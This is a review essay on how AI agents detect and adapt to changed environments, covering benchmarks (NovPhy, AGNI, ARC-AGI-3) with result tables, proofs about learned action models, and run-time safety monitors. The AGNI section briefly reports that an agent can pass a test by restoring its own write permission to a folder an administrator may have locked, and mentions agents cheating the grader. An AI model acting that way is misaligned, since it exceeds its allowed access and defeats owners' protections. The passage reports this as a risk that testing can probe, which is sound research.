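*NovPhy* (2023) tests whether agents can detect and adapt to changes in an Angry Birds world, in five types of physical situation: a single force, several forces, and objects that roll, fall or slide. If every agent fails after a change, the test may be at fault, because perhaps nobody could have adapted. *NovPhy* therefore had people play the changed games too, to show that a person could adapt to them. Their results also set a more demanding standard than a baseline agent, which an adaptive agent can beat while still learning far more slowly than a person would.

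### AGNI and broken assumptions in the terminal

SAIL-ON's evaluators wrote changes for particular games. *When Successful Strategies Fail*, from September 2026, automates this work for agents in a computer terminal. Its program, AGNI, starts with a task that GPT-5.5 has solved and looks for an assumption the solution depends on, such as permission to save files in a certain folder. It then breaks that assumption, for instance by making the folder read-only. The instructions and grading stay the same, and nobody tells the agent about the change.

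A random change might be irrelevant or make the task impossible. AGNI therefore keeps an altered task only if the original solution now fails and a revised one works. GPT-5.5 must also have solved the altered task at least once by adapting, without cheating the grader. The changes can affect what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is allowed to do, or how the environment responds.

The researchers tested seven models, with five attempts at each task. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on two of their three sets. One set contained 140 pairs of original and altered tasks from Endless Terminals, and the other contained 87 pairs from Terminal-Bench 2.

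| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, altered | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
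| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 6.9 |

GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the original Endless Terminals tasks but 13 points lower on the altered ones. The drop in points understates how badly a weak model copes, because a weak model has fewer successes to lose. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 dropped 14 points and GPT-5.4-mini dropped 29, but Mistral-Large-3 lost two thirds of its successes, compared with 39% for GPT-5.4-mini.

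GPT-5.5's scores are harder to interpret because it helped build the test. AGNI chose changes that defeated GPT-5.5's solutions, which tends to lower its scores, but discarded changes that GPT-5.5 never overcame, which tends to raise them. The other models did encounter the same changes, using the altered part of the environment in at least 90.7% of attempts and rarely succeeding by avoiding it.

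In another experiment, the researchers told the agents exactly what had changed, but not how to respond. This recovered an average of 71.7% of the performance the models had lost on Endless Terminals. At that rate, a model that had dropped from 90% to 60% would recover to about 81%. The rest of the loss came from tasks that stayed difficult even when the agent knew about the change.

This seems to conflict with SAIL-ON's finding that describing a change did little to help an agent adapt. The results probably differ because AGNI's researchers supplied a correct description before the agent had planned anything, and a language model can use a sentence in its instructions directly. SAIL-ON's agents had to work out their own descriptions during play, and some could cope without one.

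Agents that were not told about the change often saw signs of it but drew no useful conclusion. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something had changed in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. The weaker models more often repeated the command that had failed, and they gave up sooner. A GPT-5.5-based judge labelled each step, so these figures may contain errors that a human reader would have caught.

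Giving a model more time to reason often helped. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of altered tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 61.9% at its highest. But Kimi-2.6 did best at the medium setting.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to see whether adaptation can be taught. Training on ordinary tasks raised its success rate on original tasks from 36.3% to 56.9%, but on altered ones only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When half of the training tasks were altered versions of the other half, it reached 29.5% on altered tasks. This rose to 37.9% when the model also labeled the purpose of each action, such as "inspect" or "diagnose". On TB-Lite, the third set of tasks, training with altered tasks raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

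The trained model had never seen the test tasks, but AGNI had generated the changes in both the training and the test. The model may therefore have partly learned the kinds of changes AGNI tends to generate. A double-blind test of the trained model would need changes from a different source.

### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

Players of ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, start with much less information than AGNI's agents, which know their goal and most of how a terminal works. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions at each step. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to find out by acting what the objects are and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels,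 and later levels add new elements to the same basic mechanics.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. According to *VISTA* (2026), an agent that matches this baseline gets 100% for the level, one that uses fewer actions can get up to 115%, one that needs more gets partial credit, and one that does not finish gets nothing. Later levels count for more.

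When *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The same model solved about three quarters of AGNI's altered tasks. Coping with one broken assumption in a familiar setting is evidently much easier than working out an unfamiliar setting from scratch.

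Within months, the best models had caught up with people. The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes observations and actions between model and game. Between steps, ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while an alternative also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. The table combines standard-harness scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, with the scores listed in ARC Prize's *Results*.

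| Model | Standard harness | Listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Smaller models were still far behind, and several released in October and November 2026 scored under 6%. But a well-designed system can get much more out of an open model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard while running offline on a single graphics card. It tests hypotheses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions and saves the confirmed and rejected ones in files, so it does not have to rediscover them.

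ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used them to plan. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it built a maze solver for one game and added programs for guards and patrols when they appeared. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra was building and repairing a world model in these steps, in games nobody had explained to it.

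ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a player can discover that something it relied on has stopped being true, because the player knows from the start that the game is unfamiliar. Developers have known the format since March. They cannot see the hidden test games, but they can train models on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier tests in the series became vulnerable in this way.

### Changes and goals outside the tests

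Someone has to write every hidden change, or the program that generates it. Secrecy keeps developers from tailoring the agent to the test, but it does not help with changes the testers failed to imagine. A tester who listed the things pedestrians commonly do would have exposed the assumption behind the Tempe crash. Far fewer testers would have thought of the Cruise accident, in which the taxi's lidar picked up only the woman's raised leg.

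More tests of the same kind cannot close this gap. Suppose an agent handles 50 changes drawn at random from a generator. An agent that fails on 5.8% of that generator's changes would have a 5% chance of handling all 50, so the result is good evidence only against failure rates above about 6%. It puts no upper limit on the failure rate for changes the generator cannot produce.

The tests also simplify how change happens. Pinto and colleagues assume that agents know there will be only one change per trial, and that it will last. A household robot can't assume this, because it may meet two changes at once, or one that disappears before it has finished adapting. The AGNI researchers likewise say their results do not establish reliable adaptation to several changes, in very long tasks, or in open-ended use.

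These tests almost never require a system to adopt a new objective. AGNI keeps the goal fixed by design, and SAIL-ON measured performance with scores that the evaluators had chosen. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer because the player has to work out the goal, but the designers set that goal in advance and the game signals when the player reaches it. ARC Prize describes the games' rules and goals as closed-ended. Its next test, due in early 2027, will be about inventing new ideas, according to Faisal. A test of goal formulation would need a way to judge whether a goal the agent set for itself was a good one, and the agent's success in reaching it cannot show that.

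A fixed goal can reward the wrong behaviour. When AGNI makes a folder read-only, an agent can pass by restoring its own write permission and finishing the task. On a real computer, an administrator might have locked the folder to protect its contents. The AGNI researchers recognise that an agent may complete a task through harmful or forbidden actions, and suggest planting off-limits resources in tests to see whether the agent leaves them alone.

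## When learned knowledge can be proved sound

Tests show how a system coped with the changes that testers tried. A proof can also cover situations that nobody tried, as long as they meet its assumptions. Researchers have proved several such results about learned knowledge, and the usefulness of each depends largely on whether its assumptions hold where the system will work.

### Action models that err on the side of caution

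*Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers an agent for which even one failed action is unacceptable. Its example is a team of tiny robots that deliver a drug inside a human body and probably could not make a new plan if the first one failed. Such an agent cannot learn by trial and error, so it learns only from records of plans that worked, for instance while a human operator controlled it. The records give the complete state before and after every action.

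The method treats a state as a set of facts. It keeps as a precondition of an action every fact that held before all the recorded uses of that action. It keeps as an effect every fact that became true during any of them. If the records show action a leading from states s to states s′, then

pre(a) = ⋂ s and eff(a) = ⋃ (s′ \ s)

where ⋂ keeps what all the earlier states have in common, and ⋃ collects everything that was new afterwards.

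Suppose a delivery truck has driven from A to B three times, and the records describe the truck, a parcel, the headlights, a gate and the road.

| Use | Truck | Parcel | Headlights | Gate | Road | Preconditions kept so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At A | At B | On | Open | Dry | All five facts |
| 2 | At A | On the truck | On | Open | Dry | Truck at A, headlights on, gate open, road dry |
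| 3 | At A | At C | On | Open | Wet | Truck at A, headlights on, gate open |

Each time the truck drove from A to B, the only new fact afterwards was that the truck was at B. The agent therefore learns that driving from A to B puts the truck at B, and that it requires the truck to be at A with its headlights on and the gate open.

In reality, the truck might need only an open gate, and driving might switch the headlights on automatically. The learned model would then be wrong to require that the headlights be on before the truck drives, and it would omit the effect of driving on them. But these mistakes can never make a plan fail, because the model allows driving only when the headlights are already on, and they then stay on, as the model predicts.

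The general proof follows the same reasoning. Every real precondition must have held each time the action succeeded, so the agent kept it and never attempts an impossible action. If a real effect never appears as a change in the records, that fact must already have been true before every recorded use. The agent will have kept it as a precondition, so it will also be true before the next use. The model therefore predicts the resulting state correctly. The same argument applies to each later action, so every plan the agent finds with this model will reach the goal.

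The agent pays for this with completeness. If the truck's headlights are off, it cannot plan to drive to B unless it has also learned how to switch them on. Stern and Juba calculate how many records are enough. With |A| actions and |X| variables that have at most d values each, it is sufficient to have

m ≥ (2 ln d) · (|A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

recorded plans. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent will then be able to solve all but a fraction ε of new problems that have a solution. If the truck has 12 actions, the five variables in the table have at most four values each, and ε and δ are both 5%, about 9,250 plans suffice. Doubling the number of variables raises this only to about 12,600, but halving ε doubles it.

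Even then, the agent's failure to find a plan is hard to interpret. If nine in ten problems have a solution and the agent misses 5% of those, it will find no plan for 14.5% of all problems, even though a plan exists in 31% of these cases.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) addresses this weakness by considering all the models that fit the records, from the most cautious to the most optimistic. The most optimistic model has as few preconditions and as many effects as the records allow. In the truck example, driving to B would have no preconditions and could even have the effect of opening the gate, since the gate was open after every recorded drive. A plan based on this model may well fail, but if the agent can find no plan even with this model, none exists. The agent can also use failures to refine the model. For example, if the truck once failed to get through when only the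 gate was different, the agent would know that the gate matters.

*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) extends the cautious approach to general action descriptions, in which a record of one truck can also be evidence about another.

Stern and Juba's proof requires that the records be complete and correct, that the results of actions be certain, and that actions still work as they did when they were recorded. If the owner of the gate replaces it with one that closes by itself, the old records describe an action that no longer exists, and the agent has to detect the change before it can know which records to discard. The estimate of how many records are enough also requires that new problems come from the same source as the recorded ones.

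The most demanding assumption is that the agent's variables are adequate. Suppose the road from A to B crosses a bridge that can bear five tonnes, all the recorded loads were light, and no variable describes weight. The agent will plan to drive a ten-tonne load across the bridge. It has no way to record that a load is light, so it cannot keep "light load" as a precondition, and the proof fails at its first step.

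This can happen even with a carefully designed vocabulary. The simulated kitchen used to test *SkillWrapper* had eight built-in predicates that were supposed to describe every possible state. None meant "nothing is on top of this", and a robot that planned with them tried to take objects from the bottom of a stack.

### Which symbols an agent's skills require

In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) derive the vocabulary from the agent's skills instead of assuming that somebody has supplied the right one. A skill is a program for controlling the agent's body, such as "pick up the key", and it can start only from certain states. A robot may receive a huge amount of data from its cameras and joints, but to find out whether a sequence of skills will work, it only has to know whether each skill is sure to leave it in a state where the next one can start.

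Let Z₀ be the set of states the robot may start in, Zᵢ the set of states it may be in after the i-th skill, and Iᵢ the set of states in which the i-th skill can start. The robot can be certain of completing the plan if and only if

Zᵢ₋₁ ⊆ Iᵢ for every skill i in the plan.

For example, suppose a driving skill always stops the robot within 5 centimetres of a mark, and a grasping skill works anywhere within 8 centimetres of it. The robot can then safely plan to drive and then grasp. If the driving skill sometimes stops 10 centimetres away, the plan may usually work, but it isn't guaranteed to.

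Konidaris and colleagues prove that a vocabulary is sufficient for this kind of planning if it can express the set of states in which each skill can start and the set of states it can lead to. They argue that a vocabulary must also be able to do this, because the condition above is an exact test and any other correct test would have to express the same thing. A robot that has to open a lock with a key, and has skills for approaching, picking up and using things, needs only four yes-or-no facts: whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key and whether the lock is open. These facts suffice both in a tiny grid world and for a real robot in a real room.

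Working out which states a skill can lead to may be arbitrarily hard, so a second theorem covers only skills that set some variables to values that don't depend on the starting state and leave all other variables unchanged. For such skills, Konidaris and colleagues give a procedure for building symbols that predict exactly which states the agent could be in after any plan. Under a weaker condition, the predicted states may be slightly wrong, but the agent still judges correctly whether it can carry out the plan.

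In a simulated playroom that an agent perceives through 33 continuous measurements, the procedure produced 20 symbols. With these, a standard planner took less than 3 milliseconds to find a 13-step plan for making a monkey cry out, which requires the agent to turn on music, switch off the light and throw a ball at a bell. The plan was certain to work however the objects in the room were arranged.

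In this demonstration, Konidaris and colleagues described the skills by hand. When they had a program learn the descriptions from 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples per set, the guarantee no longer applied. Moving the agent's hand to an object leaves it within 0.05 units of the object, which is also how close it must be to press a button. One learned description put this limit at about 0.046 units on one side of the green button. A hand at 0.048 units could press the button, but the planner would treat the press as impossible and reject plans that work. A limit set too wide would be more dangerous, because the planner would accept plans that can fail. Konidaris and colleagues conclude that even in a simulation without noise, learned symbols "are in practice always approximate".

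A third theorem therefore covers plans that only probably work. The probability of completing a plan is the product of the probabilities that each skill can start, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If this probability is 98% for each of ten skills, the agent has an 82% chance of completing the plan. This result suits real robots better, but the agent has to estimate the probabilities from experience, and the theorem does not guarantee that those estimates are correct.

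A vocabulary built this way is adequate only for the skills the agent built it from. Konidaris (2015) notes in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* that an agent that adds skills must also build a new representation. For instance, an agent that learns to break through a fence may need a symbol for a gap in the fence. *Learning Portable Representations* points out that the symbols are also tied to the task in which the agent learned them. The method cannot make up for a missing sensor either, such as one that would weigh the truck's load.

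### Guarantees for invented predicates

SkillWrapper combines this line of work with predicate invention by a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model used here to interpret images. The robot starts with no predicates. It tries out its skills and asks the foundation model for a new predicate when its current ones cannot distinguish a success from a failure. The developers describe this as the first method of its kind to use proofs about soundness and completeness to guide the invention of predicates. They prove three main results, but none guarantees that a robot's learned model is sound after a few hours of practice.

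The first result is that a correct model is sound and complete. A model is correct if, for every skill and every possible state, it is right about whether the skill would succeed there and whether the state is one the skill aims for. This gives designers a target, but getting a correct model is the difficult part. The soundness guarantee also does not cover plans that pass through a state where the model makes two conflicting predictions about the same skill.

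The second result is that once the robot has enough predicates to resolve every conflict between a recorded success and a recorded failure, its model agrees with all the recorded attempts. This does not limit its errors in new situations.

The third result does concern new attempts. It assumes that the foundation model always judges correctly whether a predicate holds, and that the learned model belongs to a fixed, finite set H of candidates. After K rounds of practice, the probability that the model's average error exceeds ε is then at most

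|H| · e^(−Kε)

in the simplest version of the bound. The error therefore approaches zero as practice continues. But H is enormous. For a robot with five skills, three objects and five predicates that each describe a single object, the paper's formula allows H to have more candidates than a number with 500 million digits. At that size, the bound calls for about 24 billion rounds of practice to ensure an error of at most 5%. The average also covers only the kinds of attempts the robot made during practice, so a situation it never practised in has no weight.

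In practice, the robots learned much faster. In the simulated kitchen, a two-armed robot took at most five rounds to outperform every system that had no expert help. The developers also included impossible tasks there to test soundness, since a robot with a sound model would never find a plan for one.

| Source of the action model | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Impossible tasks recognised |
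|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| Simulator's own predicates | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| SkillWrapper, but practising at random | 4% | 0% | 100% |

The robot that practised at random recognised every impossible task only because it could plan almost nothing. On a real robot arm, SkillWrapper recognised only 67% of the impossible tasks, and the model written by a human expert recognised 47%. A common cause of failure was the foundation model misreading the camera images, an error the third theorem assumes never happens.

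SkillWrapper also has to tolerate such errors while it learns, so it discards small groups of unusual outcomes as noise. This is sensible for a real robot, but the second result relies on the robot keeping every success. A rare outcome that the robot discards could be the first sign that the environment has changed.

### Changing a plan without breaking a verified property

Engineers can prove that an agent will never do certain things, and make sure that this stays true when it learns. They may then not need to prove that everything it has learned is correct. Gordon (2000) developed this approach in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* for agents whose plans have a finite number of states and conditions for moving between them. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. That law is too general to check directly, so Gordon replaces it with specific properties,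 such as "Never delete a user's file".

A model checker is a program that examines every state the plan can reach and either confirms that the property holds or returns a counterexample. In Gordon's framework, engineers check the plan before they deploy the agent. The agent may then adapt its plan to unexpected situations, but it runs the check again after each change. If the check fails, the agent repairs the plan or tries a different change.

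The checks can take too long for an agent that has to act quickly. Gordon gives the example of two rovers and a lander on another planet. Each rover's plan has two states and the lander's has three, so together they have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. But 20 rovers with two states each would have more than a million.

Gordon therefore looked for changes that cannot break a property, and proved that certain combinations of changes and properties need no new check. A change that only removes options shows why. Suppose engineers have verified that a rover never hands over samples while the lander is transmitting, which means that no sequence of actions allowed by the plans contains such a handover. If the rover then makes one of its rules stricter, so that the plans allow fewer sequences and no new ones, the property must still hold. A change that adds an option could allow a new sequence, so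 it may need a check. For changes without a guarantee, Gordon developed methods that recheck only what the change could affect. In the most extreme case, this was about half a billion times faster than a standard check.

However, an agent that can only remove options becomes more and more restricted, and may eventually have none left. Learning in an open world often requires adding options. When an agent learns to get past a fence, for example, using the new skill adds sequences of actions that nobody has verified.

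*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposes a system that would check such additions. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, which these agents use to build their plans. The agent keeps a description of each action's preconditions and expected results. If an action repeatedly fails to produce the expected results, the agent marks its description as out of date and looks for a replacement action. If it finds none, it learns a new description. A planner then revises the plan, and a model checker verifies that it still has the required safety properties.

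The new check matters even if the plan stays the same. Suppose a Mars rover has a 60% charge and must drive from A to B and then to C, finishing with at least 20%. If each drive uses 15%, the rover will finish with 30%, so the plan passes. The rover then learns that a rockfall has lengthened the route to B, and that this drive will use 30%. Under the new description, the same plan fails because the rover would reach C with 15%.

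Stringer and colleagues had not built the system when they proposed it. They assume that every report the agent receives is correct, and they warn that the approach may be unsuitable where learning from failure is dangerous. A drone, for example, may be safer making a controlled stop. The model checker only verifies the plan against the new description of the drive, which may itself be wrong. If the rover used 30% of its charge because a wheel was stuck that morning, it may later reject a good plan. If it underestimates how much charge the drive uses, it may verify a plan that leaves it stranded.

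### When an agent can discover an action it lacks

Rechecking a plan is of no use if the agent never finds the action that would solve its problem. Innes and Lascarides guarantee that an agent will overcome its ignorance, but only with the help of an expert who makes no mistakes. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, ask what an agent can achieve without such help, provided it knows that it may be missing something. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to collect rewards.)

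Their agent has a special action, "explore", which sometimes reveals an action it did not know about. Let D(t) be the probability that the t-th attempt to explore succeeds, if exactly one action is missing and all earlier attempts have failed. The probability that the action is still missing after t attempts is

(1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(t)).

The table gives this probability for three ways in which the chance of success might develop.

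| D(t) | Still missing after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 / (t + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 / (t + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

In the last case, the probability never falls below one half, however long the agent explores. If the best action it knows earns 2 points each time and the missing one earns 10, no learning method can raise its expected reward above 6 points.

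Halpern and colleagues prove that, if no attempt is certain to succeed, the outcome depends on whether the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is infinite. If it is, as in the first two rows, the agent can learn to act almost as well as if it had known every action from the start. If the sum is finite, as in the last row, where it is about 0.64, no method can guarantee this. Even an infinite sum may not help much in practice, because if it grows extremely slowly, the time the agent needs grows exponentially as the required certainty increases. In such cases, Halpern and colleagues advise designers to have human engineers work out the actions instead.

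The theorem also gives the number of times an agent should explore in each state before concluding that there is nothing more to find there. For a 95% chance of overall success, an agent with ten states should explore 669 times in each if 1% of its attempts succeed when something is missing.

To use this rule, the agent must know D, which may be possible if there is a finite list of things to try. Halpern and colleagues mention learning to fly a helicopter, where an agent can divide the possible control movements into a finite number of combinations and test them at random, so that the chance of success stays the same. In an open world, nobody can calculate the probability of discovering something that nobody has thought of. The agent may not learn much from its own failures either. A run of 100 failures has a probability of 37% in the first row of the table and 50.5% in the last, so it hardly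 helps the agent distinguish between them. The agent should keep exploring in the first case but has almost nothing to gain from exploring in the last.

The model also assumes that exploring does not change the state of the world. After finding a new action, the agent has to try it many times in each state to learn its effects. A video-game player can do this, but for Stern and Juba's medical robots even one failed attempt would be unacceptable.

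### What a proof checker can do for mathematics

Halpern and colleagues also count the search for a mathematical proof as exploration. A mathematician may know how valuable a proof of some conjecture would be without having any idea what it looks like. If the search succeeds, the proof can be verified by a proof checker, a program that confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The check does not depend on how anyone found the proof, so an AI system can search using methods that nobody understands or trusts.

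A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign in a long proof, but a proof checker rejects any step that does not follow. The validity of a checked proof therefore does not depend on how carefully someone has read it.

People still have to make sure that the checked statement is the one they care about. Suppose somebody proves that every number with a certain property is even, but has mistyped the definition so that no number has the property. The proof is valid but establishes nothing about the numbers they had in mind. This problem resembles that of an inadequate vocabulary, but it is easier to solve because mathematicians can read the definitions, test them on known examples and compare them with the usual ones, and the definitions stay fixed.

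Checking a plan with a model checker is much like checking a proof, because both confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises. In mathematics, the premises are agreed axioms. For the delivery truck, they are claims about gates, roads and loads, and no program has a complete list of the relevant facts to check them against. One failed drive can show that a premise is false, but a thousand successful drives cannot show that it is true, since they may all have been with light loads. The same drives also fit many different concepts, as Goodman's example of green and "grue" emeralds illustrates. And unlike a proved theorem, a premise that is true today may become false tomorrow if the bridge deteriorates.

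Mistakes outside mathematics, such as sending a truck over a bridge that collapses under it, are also harder to undo than a faulty proof, which a mathematician can withdraw.

A proof about a learned model thus does not establish that the agent's concepts include everything relevant, that its sensors are accurate, or that its actions still work as they did when it learned about them. It also does not establish that the property or goal is the right one. For example, the program that managed a vaccine refrigerator could have proved that its plan would keep the vaccines "cold" and still have frozen every dose.

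Engineers can sometimes make a premise true by controlling the environment. If a depot weighs every load and turns away any truck too heavy for its bridge, the agents that work there need no concept of weight to cross it safely. A proof that assumes the bridge can carry every truck admitted holds as long as the depot keeps weighing loads and the bridge doesn't weaken. No one controls enough of the environment on public roads to do this for every premise.

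## Limiting the harm from knowledge that has not been proved

A robot in a busy warehouse or a car on a public road has to act on knowledge that nobody has proved. Engineers can still limit the damage from a mistake by putting a verified safeguard around the part that learns, and by restricting what the system does with new knowledge until there is more evidence for it.

### Handing control to a simpler component

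In *run-time assurance*, an unproved component controls the system as long as a monitor finds that a safe response is still available. If the system is about to lose that option, the monitor hands control to a simpler component that engineers have verified. The US Air Force uses this arrangement in F-16 fighters, where the unproved component is the pilot. If a computer predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The system entered service in 2014 and has saved several pilots.

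This suits systems that learn, because the proof has to cover only the monitor and the fallback. The learned component can change every day without invalidating the proof.

Suppose a delivery robot drives at speed v and brakes with a deceleration of a. It stops within a distance

d = v² / (2a).

A robot moving at 2 m/s with a deceleration of 1 m/s² needs 2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore lets the learned component drive at that speed only while at least 2 metres ahead are clear, plus the 0.2 metres the robot travels between checks if the monitor checks ten times a second. If spilled oil halves the deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the robot needs 4 metres to stop. If the monitor then applies the brakes 2 metres from an obstacle, the robot hits it at 1.4 m/s. The monitor and the brakes worked as designed, but the proof that the robot would stop in time assumed a deceleration it could not reach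 on the oily floor.

A monitor also covers only the dangers its designers listed. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) describes a water heater that adjusts its own controller. The water must not leave the heater at more than 90°C for longer than 2 seconds, so a separate monitor measures the temperature and, if necessary, closes a valve and cuts the power. This safeguard works whatever the controller has learned about heating. But if the controller learned to keep the water at 35°C, the monitor would never act, even though Legionella bacteria thrive at that temperature.

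### Why each action can be safe and the sequence dangerous

Some monitors are action filters, which forbid an action if it would lead to a dangerous state in the next step. Sifakis objects that this gives only local protection. A series of permitted actions, combined with events the system does not control, can still leave it in a state with no safe way out.

Suppose the robot is driving at 2 m/s towards a wall 3.5 metres away, on a dry floor, and a filter checks it every half second. The robot covers 1 metre between checks. At 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 metres, driving on for another half second would not cause a collision, so the filter allows it. At 0.5 metres the filter forbids driving on, but the robot needs 2 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 1.7 m/s.

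The solution is to check for more than the absence of a collision. Let K be a set of safe states from which the fallback always has an action that keeps the system in K, whatever the environment does. The monitor then permits an action only if it is certain to keep the system in K. Although the monitor still checks one action at a time, the system never runs out of safe actions, because every state in K has one. For the robot, K contains the states in which the braking distance, v² / (2a), is no more than the distance to the wall. At 2.5 metres from the wall, moving another metre would leave too little room to brake, so the monitor makes the robot brake immediately, and it stops half a metre from the wall.

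Sifakis's objection does not rule this out, because he makes an exception for checks that are part of the method for generating plans, and his own account of a safe plan includes much the same condition. It is less clear that anyone can work out K for a real system. One formula is enough for a robot facing a wall, but the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps, and a car in traffic has to account for the actions of everyone around it.

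Even if engineers can calculate K, the guarantee may require the robot to move too slowly to be useful. A robot passing a doorway can go no faster than 1 m/s if people may step out half a metre ahead of it, and no faster than about 0.3 m/s if they may step out 5 centimetres ahead. Designers usually avoid this by assuming that people will behave reasonably, but that is another assumption made at design time, and the Tempe crash involved an assumption of that kind.

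K also depends on the model engineers used to calculate it, so a set based on a deceleration of 1 m/s² offers no protection on oil. The fallback itself may also be dangerous, as it was when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a woman underneath it. A fallback that is safe for one vehicle can be harmful when many use it. Sifakis describes a fleet of driverless cars that blocked an intersection for hours because each acted independently and none could clear the jam alone. A rule that every car stops when in doubt could cause a similar jam, which might trap an ambulance.

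### Recalculating a guarantee during operation

The robot could measure its deceleration instead of treating it as a constant. Suppose its recent stops are compatible with any value between 0.5 and 1 m/s². With 2 metres clear, the monitor should use the lower value and limit the robot to √(2 × 0.5 × 2), or 1.4 m/s. The robot moves more slowly but is still guaranteed to stop in time, and it can speed up again once it has evidence that the floor is dry.

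In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes to do this for whole world models. Whenever an agent revises its model, a verifier would recalculate how well the agent's behaviour meets its specification, such as "deliver the package and never collide with a worker". If the safety margin fell below a threshold, the verifier could reject a risky change, send the agent to collect more data or have it refine the model. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. The robot has never seen the forklifts that use the shortcut, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified.

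The proposal builds on *safe policy improvement*, a family of methods that keep every world model still plausible given the data and accept a new way of acting only if it is an improvement under all of them. Suppose the robot's usual route takes 60 seconds. The shortcut takes 40 seconds if no forklifts use it, 55 if a few do and 90 if many do. While the robot's data are compatible with heavy forklift traffic, it should keep to its usual route. Once the data rule that out, it can switch, even if it does not know whether there are a few forklifts or none.

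Delgrange, whose paper is a research agenda without experiments, writes that existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and work only for small problems. Even with more computing power, the set of plausible models would protect the robot only if one of them is close to the truth, and a robot with no concept of a forklift may have no model that includes one. Measurements can also come too late, because the robot learns that a floor is slippery by braking on it. Its last ten stops on dry concrete are no evidence about a patch of oil 2 metres ahead.

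### Accepting new knowledge in stages

How much evidence a system needs before it changes itself depends on what the change could affect. Diemert and Weber classify changes by what designers must show in the *safety case*, an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. They illustrate each type with the water heater.

| Type | What the heater may change | What the safety case must show |
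|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its controller, with a separate monitor in place | The changes cannot interfere with the monitor |
| I | Which of ten prepared settings it uses | Every setting is safe in all intended conditions |
| II | Which setting it uses, where some are safe only for cold, fast-flowing water | Those conditions hold now, and the heater can cope if they end or this is very unlikely |
| III | The neural network that controls the heating | The heater's own tests of a new network are suitable, and it reacts to warning signs |

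An agent that forms a concept nobody foresaw makes a Type III change, unless an independent safeguard covers everything the concept could affect. Nobody could have checked the concept in advance, so the system has to test it during operation. The usual proposal is to let new knowledge gain influence gradually. Suppose the warehouse robot concludes, after a quiet morning, that no forklifts use the shortcut.

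The robot first quarantines the conclusion, storing it without acting on it. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026) recommends that an agent record the source and time of everything it remembers, accept an update only if its knowledge stays consistent, and look for fresh evidence when its confidence in a memory is low. The paper acknowledges that consistency does not make a claim true. For example, "No forklifts use the shortcut" is false, even though it contradicts nothing the robot knows.

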